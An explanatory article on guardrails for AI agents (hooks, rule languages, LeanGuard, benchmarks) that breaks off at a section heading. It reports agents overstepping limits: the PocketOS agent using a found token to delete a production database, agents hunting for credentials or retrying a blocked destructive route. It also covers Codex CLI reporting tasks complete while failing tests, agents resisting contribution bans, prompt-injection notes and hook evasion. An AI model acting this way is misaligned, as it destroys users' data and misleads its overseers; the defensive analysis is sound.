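# Operational guardrails for AI agents and how they interact with self-correction

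## What is an operational guardrail for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result before choosing the next. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and administer servers, where a mistake by the model can put a wrong entry in a real database. An operational guardrail is an explicit check, outside the model's reasoning, that can change what the agent does or what it tells the user. The check may be a few lines of code or a second language model. The software that runs the agent performs the check at a fixed point and applies the result, even if it conflicts with the agent's reasoning.

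Agents also fix some mistakes without any such check. For example, an agent corrects itself when it gets an error message about a date format and resends the date in the right format. Guardrails and self-correction interact whenever a guardrail blocks something, because the run usually continues and the agent has to choose another step.

### The agent loop and the places for a check

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a Friday flight to Lisbon. The agent has three tools, which are functions that software can run on its behalf. One looks up reservations, one cancels them and one issues refunds. The airline's policy allows customers to cancel the cheapest fares only within 24 hours of booking.

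The harness, which is the software around the model, puts the customer's message, the policy and a description of the tools into the model's input. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as `find_reservation` with a customer number. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The result includes the fare and the booking time, and the model now proposes `cancel_reservation`. The harness runs that too and returns a confirmation. The model then writes plain text instead of a tool call, and the harness sends the text to the customer and ends the turn.

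Coding agents work the same way. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software development agent, as a loop that takes user input and generates tool calls or replies. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single conversation turn.

At no point does the model touch the reservation database. It produces text, and the harness turns the text into an action. A check can sit at five places along that route:

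- **On the input.** Before the model reads the customer's message, a check can turn away a request that has nothing to do with travel.
- **On a proposed tool call.** Before the harness runs `cancel_reservation`, a check can compare the fare and the booking time with the 24-hour rule.
- **On a tool result.** Before the model reads the notes attached to a reservation, a check can scan them for text that poses as an instruction.
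- **On the final output.** Before the reply goes out, a check can look for another passenger's data or for a refund that the policy does not allow.
- **On completion.** When the agent declares the task done, a check can look up whether the reservation's status has actually changed.

Products differ in which places they cover. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers the first four. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users run their own checks, called hooks, when a prompt is submitted, before and after each tool call, and when the agent is about to stop. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard from Microsoft, defines eight points, including the agent's start-up and the moments before and after each model call. It has no separate point for completion, so a developer who wants to confirm that the flight is cancelled must do so in the check on the final response.

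A check covers only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world. For example, a company may inspect every request to its tool servers at a gateway, but the agent's code may bypass the gateway by opening its own network connection with `curl`, a command-line program. Chains of agents leave similar gaps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

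### What a guardrail can do

The simplest verdict is to allow the call, which the harness then runs. A guardrail can also block the call, and what it returns to the agent then matters a good deal. With a bare denial, the agent learns only that the call did not run. Feedback adds the reason, for instance that this fare closed for cancellation on Tuesday, or a hint about how to fix the problem. A guardrail can also repair the call by computing a corrected version for the harness to run instead. It can also escalate the decision to a human or stop the run altogether.

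Existing systems combine these. When a hook in Claude Code denies a call, the harness shows the model the hook's reason. A hook can also rewrite a call's arguments before the call runs. OpenAI's toolkit escalates a call by pausing the run. For example, when the agent proposes to cancel an order, the run records an interruption, a person approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from its saved state. Microsoft's specification also includes a "warn" verdict.

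Other designs apply the verdicts in sequence. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail returns structured feedback on a faulty call and lets the agent try again, up to twice in the experiments. If the fault persists, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, who receives the full history. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a guard model (a separate model that judges the agent's actions) replaces most permission prompts, works similarly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each denial includes an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the harness turns to a human, or ends the process if no human is available. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the same limits for the mode, which is now the default for most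 paying users.

Escalating to a human becomes less effective when the agent does it often. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that people who face many prompts stop reading them closely. A human who approves every cancellation by reflex adds delay and very little protection.

### Prompts, training and sandboxes

The airline could write its 24-hour rule into the agent's prompt, as most companies do at first. But Microsoft points out that a prompt instruction sits in the same stream of text as the customer's messages, retrieved documents and anything an attacker has slipped in, and nothing enforces it. The model may nearly always follow the rule. A gate is a guardrail that decides by fixed rules, without using a model, so it applies the 24-hour rule to every cancellation that reaches it.

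Safety training changes the model itself to make it less likely to propose harmful actions, even where nobody has installed a check. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will never propose one, and general training cannot include one airline's fare conditions.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the agent's programs can reach, for example by restricting them to one folder or blocking network access. It applies the same limits to every action without evaluating any of them. For the flight agent, a sandbox could block the open internet but would have to leave the reservation system reachable, so the agent could still make an improper cancellation. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs its own configuration and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. Toyoda and colleagues measure the two mechanisms separately,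 counting an action as "checked" if a policy evaluated it and as "prevented" if something like a network filter made it impossible.

### Four sources of error

Guardrails face different kinds of mistake, and a check that catches one kind can be useless against another.

Malformed calls are the simplest errors. For example, the agent passes a passenger's name where the cancellation tool expects a booking code, or writes a date in the wrong format. Ordinary validation catches these errors, and the error message can specify what to change.

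A mistake about scope is harder to spot because the call is valid. If the Lisbon booking covers four people and the customer wants to cancel only their own seat, the agent might cancel the whole reservation. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, although it could have belonged to someone else. To catch such an error, a check needs facts about the situation, such as who else is on the booking.

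An agent shows overeager initiative when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, if a fare can't be cancelled, the agent might upgrade it to a flexible ticket at the customer's expense and then cancel that. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it might use. Even when a call is well formed and aimed at the right target, the check still has to establish what the user authorised.

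The last source is text that an attacker has planted in content the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A note in the reservation record might contain an instruction to send the passenger's passport number to an outside address. A check on the incoming note or on the outgoing message could catch this.

Anthropic's own list leaves out malformed calls but includes a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which the company says it does not currently see in practice. For every item on the list, Anthropic's response is to block the action. That is sensible in the moment, but the agent's next step probably depends on the source of the problem. A malformed call has an obvious fix, whereas an overeager agent still faces the obstacle that led to the blocked action.

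### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the data and the backups in nine seconds.

The founder, Jer Crane, gave the background in a post quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. According to the extracts in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and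 did not know that it could also delete volumes.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the token carried account-wide access, the broadest kind. The agent sent an authenticated `volumeDelete` request to Railway's programming interface, which ran the deletion at once. Railway's dashboard, by contrast, allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Crane at first believed three months of bookings were gone. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests like this one, a change Tom's Hardware also reported.

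According to Techzine, the missing protections were a confirmation step, separation between environments, narrower token permissions and backups stored in a different place. Only the confirmation step is a guardrail in the sense used here. The environment and token limits would have kept the agent from reaching the production volume, while separate backups and delayed deletion limit the damage afterwards. PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, but they did not prevent the deletion.

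A format check would have let the request through because the request was well formed. A gateway in front of Railway's official agent tools would have missed it because the agent never used those tools. The check that fits this case runs in the harness, inspects the outgoing command, and requires a human to approve any deletion of a volume.

The case mixes two of the four sources of error. The deletion was overeager, because nobody had asked for it. When Crane questioned the agent, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which would also make it a mistake about scope. That explanation is weaker evidence than the request and the token, because the agent produced it after the fact, in answer to an accusing question. It seems clear that the deletion began as an attempt to fix something. Self-correction is useful because an agent that meets an obstacle can try another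 way around it, but here the other way was destructive and the agent could not undo it.

### Errors that never appear as an action

In the PocketOS case, there was at least a specific call that a guardrail could have blocked. Many failures in ordinary use involve no such call. Naik and colleagues tested six models from late 2025 on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance, using three commercial or open-source agent frameworks. The best combination of model and framework scored 74.8 out of 100. They sorted the failures into five types. The table restates each type for the flight example and gives its lowest and highest share of any model's failures.

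| Failure type | In the flight example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required call | Cancels without looking up the fare, or never issues the refund | 35.5–57.2% |
| Repeated call | Tries the same unsuitable search again and again | 20.2–32.2% |
| Wrong tool | Looks up flight times when it needs the reservation | 12.5–25.3% |
| Invalid or missing parameter | Gives the date in the wrong format | 4.5–16.6% |
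| Wrong order | Issues the refund before checking eligibility | 0.6–4.4% |

In Naik and colleagues' figures, leaving out required calls was the largest single category of failure for all six models. They conclude that stronger models mostly fail this way, at 52–57% of their failures, while weaker ones more often pick the wrong tool or repeat themselves. Two models do not fully fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4.5, the top scorer, had a share of only 46–48%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which scored in the lower half, had about 55%. The counts also depend on how the test defines a correct answer, because each scenario has one reference sequence of calls and the researchers dropped scenarios with several equally good routes.

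A filter on proposed actions has nothing to examine when the agent proposes none. A check with access to the history can catch some omissions later, such as when the agent tries to cancel without having looked up the fare. Naik and colleagues built a guardrail of this sort, which checks for required tools that the agent has skipped. But it runs before a tool executes, so it won't run if the agent tells the customer "your refund is on its way" and stops without calling the refund tool. Only a check on the final output or on completion can catch that. Agents also fail most on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on one-step scenarios and 51.2 on seven-step ones.

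### Task success, violations and false blocks

Much of the evidence on guardrails comes from two benchmarks. One of them, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tests an agent in customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent must resolve a simulated customer's request while following a written policy. Its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the state the task requires, and some tasks also check what the agent told the customer.

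*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether instructions planted in emails, web pages and other data can hijack an agent. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, each of which pairs one of those tasks with an attacker's goal. It measures how many user tasks the agent solves without an attack, how many it solves under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds.

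Task success means that the run ends with the outcome the test requires. Benign task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. A violation is an action that the applicable policy forbids. Attempted and executed violations should be counted separately. If the agent proposes a forbidden cancellation and a gate stops it, that counts as one attempted violation and no executed violations. A false block is a legitimate action that the guardrail stops.

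None of these numbers means much alone. A guardrail that blocks every call reduces executed violations to zero but makes the agent useless, so *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model before tool execution in AgentDojo, measures both attack success and task completion. Task success can also mislead when the agent should refuse a request. If a customer asks to cancel a fare that cannot be cancelled, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that did nothing passes the database check.

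The benchmark's size and scoring rules also affect how much a guardrail appears to help. The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks, so a single task moves the score by two points. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a newer release with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks, which makes its scores hard to compare with those from 2025. It also followed the benchmark's default of excluding runs that crash, including those that crash because of malformed tool calls. A guardrail that repairs malformed calls could therefore prevent many crashes but barely change the reported score.

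## How well do agents follow rules that are only written down?

Many software teams rely on written instructions, like an airline that puts its 24-hour rule in the agent's prompt. They keep these instructions in a rules file, a text document in the project's folder that lists build commands, coding conventions and things the agent must not do. The file is usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with such a file.

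### How a written rule reaches the model

When a session starts, the harness reads the file and adds its text to the model's input. Claude Code inserts it as a user message right after the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the top of the input. Rules in both places are only text, and the harness does not enforce them. Anthropic warns in *How Claude remembers your project* that it cannot guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting.

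Sometimes a written rule is missing from the model's context. Claude Code does not read `AGENTS.md` automatically, so a team has to link or import it into `CLAUDE.md`. It also loads rules from a subfolder only once the agent reads a file there. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary and reloads the main rules file from disk, but an instruction the user gave only in the chat can be lost. Hooks avoid this problem because their configuration sits outside the model's context, as Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains.

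*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rule's placement matters by putting contradictory rules in two different places and recording which one the agent followed. Over 916 runs with nine older models, the system prompt, the project's rules file and the user's message tied for first place, followed by tool descriptions and then descriptions of skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. The test used only four pairs of rules, and three of the nine models did not show the full order on their own. Still, moving a rule from the rules file to the system prompt probably gains little, while a rule that appears only in a tool's description is likely to lose to a conflicting rule in either place.

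### Compliance in everyday coding

In their main test, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that came up. Some of that compliance is coincidence, because a rule may ask for something the model would have done anyway, so the researchers also scored the rules that oppose models' usual behaviour. They identified these partly by running tasks without the rule. All 12 models did worse on them, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The compliance rates are rough, since a language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. But the gap also appears in the verdicts that code alone decided.

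In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied real projects. They generated scripts that test whether a code change follows a given instruction, and ran them on commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. The median was 100%, which means agents followed at least half of the instructions every time, but they never followed many of the others.

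Part of that split arises because an instruction that applied to a single commit can only score 0 or 100%. In a manual check of 94 of the scripts, only 71% correctly implemented their instruction. The scripts also cover only rules that leave a trace in the code, which excludes instructions such as running the linter, a program that scans code for style errors. If the split is real, though, an average compliance rate is of little use to a team, which needs to know whether agents ignore its own rule.

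### Rules that add a step and rules that stop the work

Whether agents follow a written rule seems to depend a lot on what the rule asks for. Many open-source projects now have rules for AI-written contributions, and Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents find and follow them. They collected 106 real software issues from 49 repositories with four types of rule: bans on AI contributions, requirements to disclose AI help, requirements to run certain tests before submission, and steps reserved for a human, such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal to merge a change).

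Each agent received an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, with the rules in their usual places. The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model. They ran Codex on two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Agents opened the policy file in only 12 (3.5%) of the 347 runs where the harness did not load the relevant rule automatically. Of the 248 violations in those runs, 242 happened without the agent ever opening the policy.

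Yang and colleagues then made the rule harder to miss. In one condition, they quoted it in a file that the harness loads at the start. In another, they let the agent finish unaided, and if it had broken the rule, they sent one message that named the violated clause and asked for a fix. The table gives the lowest and highest share of compliant runs among the four agents.

| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted at the start | After one feedback message |
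|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required tests | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose AI help | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule hardly changed how often agents ran the required tests, but after a single follow-up message they nearly always ran them. Disclosure also improved, although GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% because it often named the wrong company as its maker. The message worked less well for bans. When told that the project does not accept AI contributions and asked to withdraw, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. The figures for leaving a step to a human come from only nine or ten runs per agent.

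Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. They also say stronger models resist more, but their evidence from the two Codex models is 0 withdrawals in 30 against 2 in 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents may instead resist a ban because it contradicts the user, who asked for the issue to be fixed. Prohibitions themselves don't seem to be the problem, since agents tested by Huang and colleagues broke rules that forbid or cap something slightly less often than rules that demand something (20.8% against 23.8%). For the flight agent, these results suggest that "look up the fare before cancelling" is much safer to leave as a written rule than "refuse this customer and call a supervisor".

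### A rules file at a security boundary

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how a rules file affects coding agents when breaking a rule would help them finish the task. Dhuri wrote a 278-word file of rules on matters such as money, passwords and time zones. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with DeepSeek then worked on small programming projects with the rules file, a neutral file of similar length or no file. Dhuri switched off the products' own permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

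Three of the agents, all but Gemini CLI, also met four temptations:

- A service refuses a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would accept it.
- The agent's access token has expired, and a more powerful one lies in an unrelated file, next to instructions for a destructive admin command.
- A planted note asks the agent to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommends an invented software package.

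In these tests, the rules file included an extra rule against the temptation being tested. For the first three, a gate in front of the service blocked forbidden requests.

Agents tried to cross the gate in only 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. In one run with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive route, using four different request types, before it gave up and reported the block.

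Dhuri's script was meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but a mistake made it run them only with the gate. Only agents with the neutral file worked without a gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The study therefore cannot show whether the written rules work alone, because it did not measure how often agents with the rules file made forbidden requests when no gate was present. Blocked attempts are a poor substitute because the refusals revealed the gate, and an agent may behave differently once it knows a gate is there. The difference between three blocked attempts and two is also too small to be evidence either way.

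A secondary result suggests that the file had some effect. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. With the file, OpenCode tried to use the token once, and the gate blocked the request.

The file had its clearest effect on Codex CLI, which passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One line of the file required an idempotency key, a unique code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, on any operation that a client might retry. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the program where the task had not asked for it, so the hidden tests, which never send one, failed. Dhuri concedes that the file's wording supports this reading. Codex CLI's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests.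 Checking its own work did not help, because its tests relied on the same interpretation as its code.

### Written permissions and narrower tools

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured overreach in routine work, such as completing a function, deleting a file or running a test, rather than in unusual situations like Dhuri's temptations. The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks and counts 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Agents using models from 2025 altered the description supplied with a function in up to 59% of code-writing runs. When asked to run or test a function, they made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, in up to 53% of runs. The 53% figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the OpenHands framework. The same model made such changes in only 11% of runs in another framework, smolagents, so the rate depends on the framework as well as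 the model.

The researchers then added written permission rules to the prompt. The average rate over all 11 kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. These averages count failing the task as a misbehaviour, so a rise in task failures can offset a drop in other kinds. With the rules, smolagents failed to read the right files less often (39% of runs, down from 52%) but failed the task more often (44%, up from 32%).

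Narrower tools, such as an editor that can change only one function, lowered the averages to 10.5% and 15.8%, but smolagents then failed 53% of its tasks. Do and colleagues got the best results when a model chose a few relevant rules and tools for each task. The averages fell to 6.1% and 12.3%, and both frameworks failed fewer tasks than at the start. Agents in OpenHands could still bypass the new tools because they had access to the general file editor and the shell.

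### Turning the file into checks

ContextCov keeps the rules file but generates executable checks from it. A language model first uses the headings above each rule to rewrite it so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the heading "Backend" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then writes a small program for each rule. Some programs intercept shell commands before they run, while others inspect the code or the dependencies between files. Rules that need judgment go to a language model, which can only issue warnings.

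Sharma illustrates the linter with a style rule from Microsoft's VS Code editor, which forbids unnecessary parentheses around a function's single parameter. If the agent writes `(event) => {...}`, the linter's message gives the file and line number, quotes the rule, shows the offending code and suggests `event => {...}`. The agent can correct the code from this message even if it had lost track of the rule.

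Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from 12 Python projects, using OpenCode with GPT-5.2. With the rules given only as text, 67.0% of the final code changes were free of violations. The share was 88.3% with ContextCov and 50.3% when a second language model reviewed the changes and gave written criticism instead. ContextCov and the reviewing model could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

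The compliance figures are biased towards ContextCov because the agent had worked from messages produced by the same checks that scored its final code. Task success is a fairer measure, and ContextCov improved it by less. The agent resolved 57.3% of the issues with ContextCov, 53.0% with text alone and 52.3% with the critic. The effect also varied by project. On the code checker Pylint, the agent solved three of six issues with text alone and none with ContextCov.

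A generated check can also get its rule wrong. Human reviewers examined 384 violations that ContextCov had flagged in existing code and judged 82.8% of them correct, so about one in six was a false alarm. ContextCov also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" (a package manager) into a block on three rival programs throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can fix a false block by writing a more precise rule, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. That is reasonable when a developer is watching, but an agent working overnight has nobody there to fix the rule. Compiling Dhuri's idempotency rule strictly might have imposed Codex CLI's interpretation on all four agents.

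### Which rules need enforcement

A rule can stay as text if violations are easy to find and undo. This covers naming conventions, project layout and preferred libraries. Rules too vague for code to check, such as those about the tone of a reply, can also stay as text. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code, recommending rules files for style and quality guidelines and enforced settings for blocking commands, tools or file paths. Text works best when it is short and specific, and Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines.

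For required steps, such as running the tests or looking up the fare, the written rule should stay, but a check should also confirm that the step happened and send the agent a message if it did not. In the contribution-rules study, one such message was usually enough.

Enforcement is necessary where one violation does lasting damage, such as deleting data or using a credential found by accident. It is also necessary where obeying means giving up the task, as when a project bans AI contributions and the agent's task is to submit code to it. A low rate of attempted violations is not enough protection in these cases, since PocketOS had written safety rules and still lost its database to a single call. For bans and required human sign-offs, Yang and colleagues recommend a control that the agent cannot skip, such as an automatic check that blocks the merge or a mandatory human review.

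## How does a rule-based check decide on a tool call?

A rule-based check runs ordinary code on a proposed tool call and any facts the code can look up. The same call with the same facts always gets the same verdict. But somebody has to turn each written rule into code first, and code can't apply common sense to cases that don't fit.

### A hook that allows or blocks

The simplest gate is a hook that runs before a tool call. In an example from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The harness checks that the call uses the shell tool and that the command is an `rm` command. Both match, so it runs the user's script on the call. The script searches the command for the text `rm -rf`, finds it and returns a denial, so the harness blocks the call. If the script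 had found nothing, it would not have approved the call, which would still have gone through the usual permission checks.

An agent can easily evade a text search like this by accident. The command `rm -fr` deletes the same folder but does not contain the text `rm -rf`. The hook would also have missed the PocketOS deletion, which was a web request. Anthropic describes the filter that selects commands for a hook as best-effort and recommends the product's permission system for a hard block.

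Hooks can also look up facts. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, built one for coding agents that request outdated software packages because they recall old version numbers from training. Before the agent saves a list of packages, the hook looks up each one in the public registry. In their example, the agent requests version 1.26.4 of numpy when 2.5.4 is available, along with a nonexistent package, `numpyfast`. The hook blocks the write and returns numpy's current version number. Without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs. With it, 39 of the 42 runs that began with an outdated version ended on the latest one.

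Code can check this rule exactly, but the rule is not always right. Agents in the study sometimes chose an older release on purpose, for compatibility with other software. The hook compares only version numbers, so it blocks these deliberate choices along with versions the agent chose from outdated memory.

If a hook script crashes in Claude Code, the tool call usually goes ahead. A script blocks a call by exiting with code 2, and most other codes let the call through, including 1, which programs conventionally use to report failure. The call usually also goes through if the script times out or its path is mistyped, so a broken safety hook can remain in the configuration without blocking anything. Users can change this by setting the hook's `onFailure` option to "block".

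### Trigger, condition and enforcement action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small rule language that separates the decisions a hook script mixes together. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and an enforcement action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a proposed transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement action is to ask the user. The payment to the son goes through, but a payment to a new colleague also called Bob would pause for approval.

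The airline's 24-hour rule would look like this in AgentSpec's syntax:

```
rule @late_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check
  is_cheapest_fare
  booked_over_24_hours_ago
enforce
  stop
end
```

Each line under `check` names a predicate, a small function that returns true or false and can use the user's request and the history of the run. The rule takes effect only if every predicate returns true. A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment, or the agent's declaration that it has finished, so the same language can also express a check on completion.

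AgentSpec has four general enforcement actions. It can end the run, ask the user, or carry out a predefined action instead. The fourth, `llm_self_examine`, tells the model which rule its plan breaks and lets it plan a different action, so fixed code detects the problem and the agent chooses how to correct it.

An action that matches no rule runs, so a lot depends on how the rule's author words the conditions. In tests with a simulated household robot, one rule stops the robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. The rule stops the robot from pouring on a laptop, but also on any harmless object the author forgot to list. If the rule instead listed things that must stay dry, it would let the robot pour on anything missing from the list.

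Wang and colleagues also tested hand-written rules on a coding agent that received risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the programs it wrote. The researchers inspected these programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, including all 24 flagged for unsafe handling of stored data. These false alarms are tolerable when the rule only asks a person, but the `stop` enforcement action would have wrongly blocked all 58 programs.

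OpenAI's o1 model could write some of the rules. About 96% of what its rules for the robot flagged was hazardous (precision), and they caught about 71% of the hazards (recall).

### What counts as evidence

A predicate is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If a note in a reservation says that the customer has already agreed to a charge, a gate that trusts the note will let the charge through, even if the note is wrong. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address this in *LEANGUARD* by restricting what the gate may treat as evidence. They wrote their gate, LeanGuard, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about the code.

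In LeanGuard, the agent makes ordinary tool calls and never sees Lean. The host software intercepts each call and treats its contents as untrusted. An adapter then takes a snapshot of the real database, validates the call's arguments and works out the facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order. LeanGuard also keeps a journal of earlier events in the run. The gate bases its decision on the snapshot and the journal, and never accepts text in a tool result or the model's claims as evidence.

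Consent needs special handling because customers give it in conversation. When an action requires the customer's approval, the host records the action, its arguments, the order it affects, the state of the database and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches that record and the customer has not revoked it, and it can be used only once. A "yes" to one exchange therefore cannot authorise a different exchange or a repeat of the same one.

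### LeanGuard's admission formula

A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules. A *permit* places an action in a class that the agent may perform. A *requirement* adds a condition that must hold, and a *forbid* rules an action out. For each proposed call, LeanGuard combines the call, the facts from the adapter and the history into a context $c$. It then applies this formula:

$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \lnot f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

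Here $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. LeanGuard allows the call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds and the evaluation produced no error. If no permit applies, the first condition fails, so LeanGuard denies any action that the policy does not cover, which is the reverse of AgentSpec's default. Because all four conditions must hold, a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement.

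Many rules depend on what happened earlier, such as looking up a fare before cancelling a flight. LeanGuard expresses these with three operators:

- **PREVIOUS** is true if a property held at the preceding relevant event. For the flight agent, it could check that the last thing to happen to this reservation was a successful lookup.
- **ONCE** is true if a matching event happened at any earlier point. It could check that the agent has looked up the fare at some time during the conversation.
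- **SINCE** is true if a condition has held without interruption since some earlier event. It could check that the reservation has stayed active ever since the customer's identity was verified.

A policy can limit each operator to a time window, for example by requiring a confirmation from the last ten minutes. It can also limit the operator to one person, conversation or resource. Otherwise, an agent that handles two reservations in turn could satisfy a rule about one by looking up the other.

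LeanGuard adds an admitted call to the history before the tool runs, so the history includes actions whose results are still unknown. If the connection drops during a refund, the record remains, and a rule that allows only one refund will stop the agent from sending another. Retrying after an unclear response is a common form of self-correction, but here it could pay the customer twice.

### Denial when evidence is missing

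The last part of the formula, $\text{ErrorFree}(c)$, covers missing or malformed data. For example, a rule may allow a refund only if the order has *not* already been refunded. If the database returns no refund status, LeanGuard treats the missing value as an error rather than as "false", and denies the call. A carelessly written program might treat it as "not refunded" and approve the call. Denying a call when a check hits an error is called failing closed. Claude Code's hooks fail open by default, which means that an error in the hook doesn't block the call.

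Failing closed can block legitimate calls. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 72 calls because of a fault in how the adapter handled prices, regardless of whether the calls were legitimate. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half of these were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything. This design therefore suits an airline agent with three well-defined tools much better than a coding agent with a shell.

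### A retail exchange, before and after confirmation

Sankar and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an online shop. A customer wants to exchange a delivered item, and the exchange costs extra. An attacker has planted a note in a tool result. The note says that the customer has already approved the exchange, and it directs the price difference to the attacker's gift card. An unguarded agent follows the note and makes the exchange without asking the customer.

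With LeanGuard in place, the agent proposes the same call. The table shows how the formula applies to this call and to the one the agent makes after the customer confirms.

| Part of the formula | First call | Call after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: the tool belongs to the shop's agent | True | True |
| Requirement: the customer has logged in and owns the order | True | True |
| Requirement: the agent has read the order's status, and the order has arrived | True | True |
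| Requirement: no earlier exchange of this order | True | True |
| Requirement: the payment method is on the customer's account | **False** | True |
| Requirement: the customer has confirmed this exact exchange | **False** | True |
| Forbids that apply | None | None |
| Errors | None | None |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |

After denying the call, LeanGuard gives the agent the failed rules and a hint. The agent then asks the customer to confirm, and the customer does so on a separate trusted screen. To pass, the new call must also name a payment method on the customer's account, a requirement the first call failed.

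The second call passes the rule against repeated exchanges because LeanGuard never sent the first one to the shop's system and so recorded no exchange. Once LeanGuard admits the second call, a third, identical call would fail that rule, and the confirmation would already be used up.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

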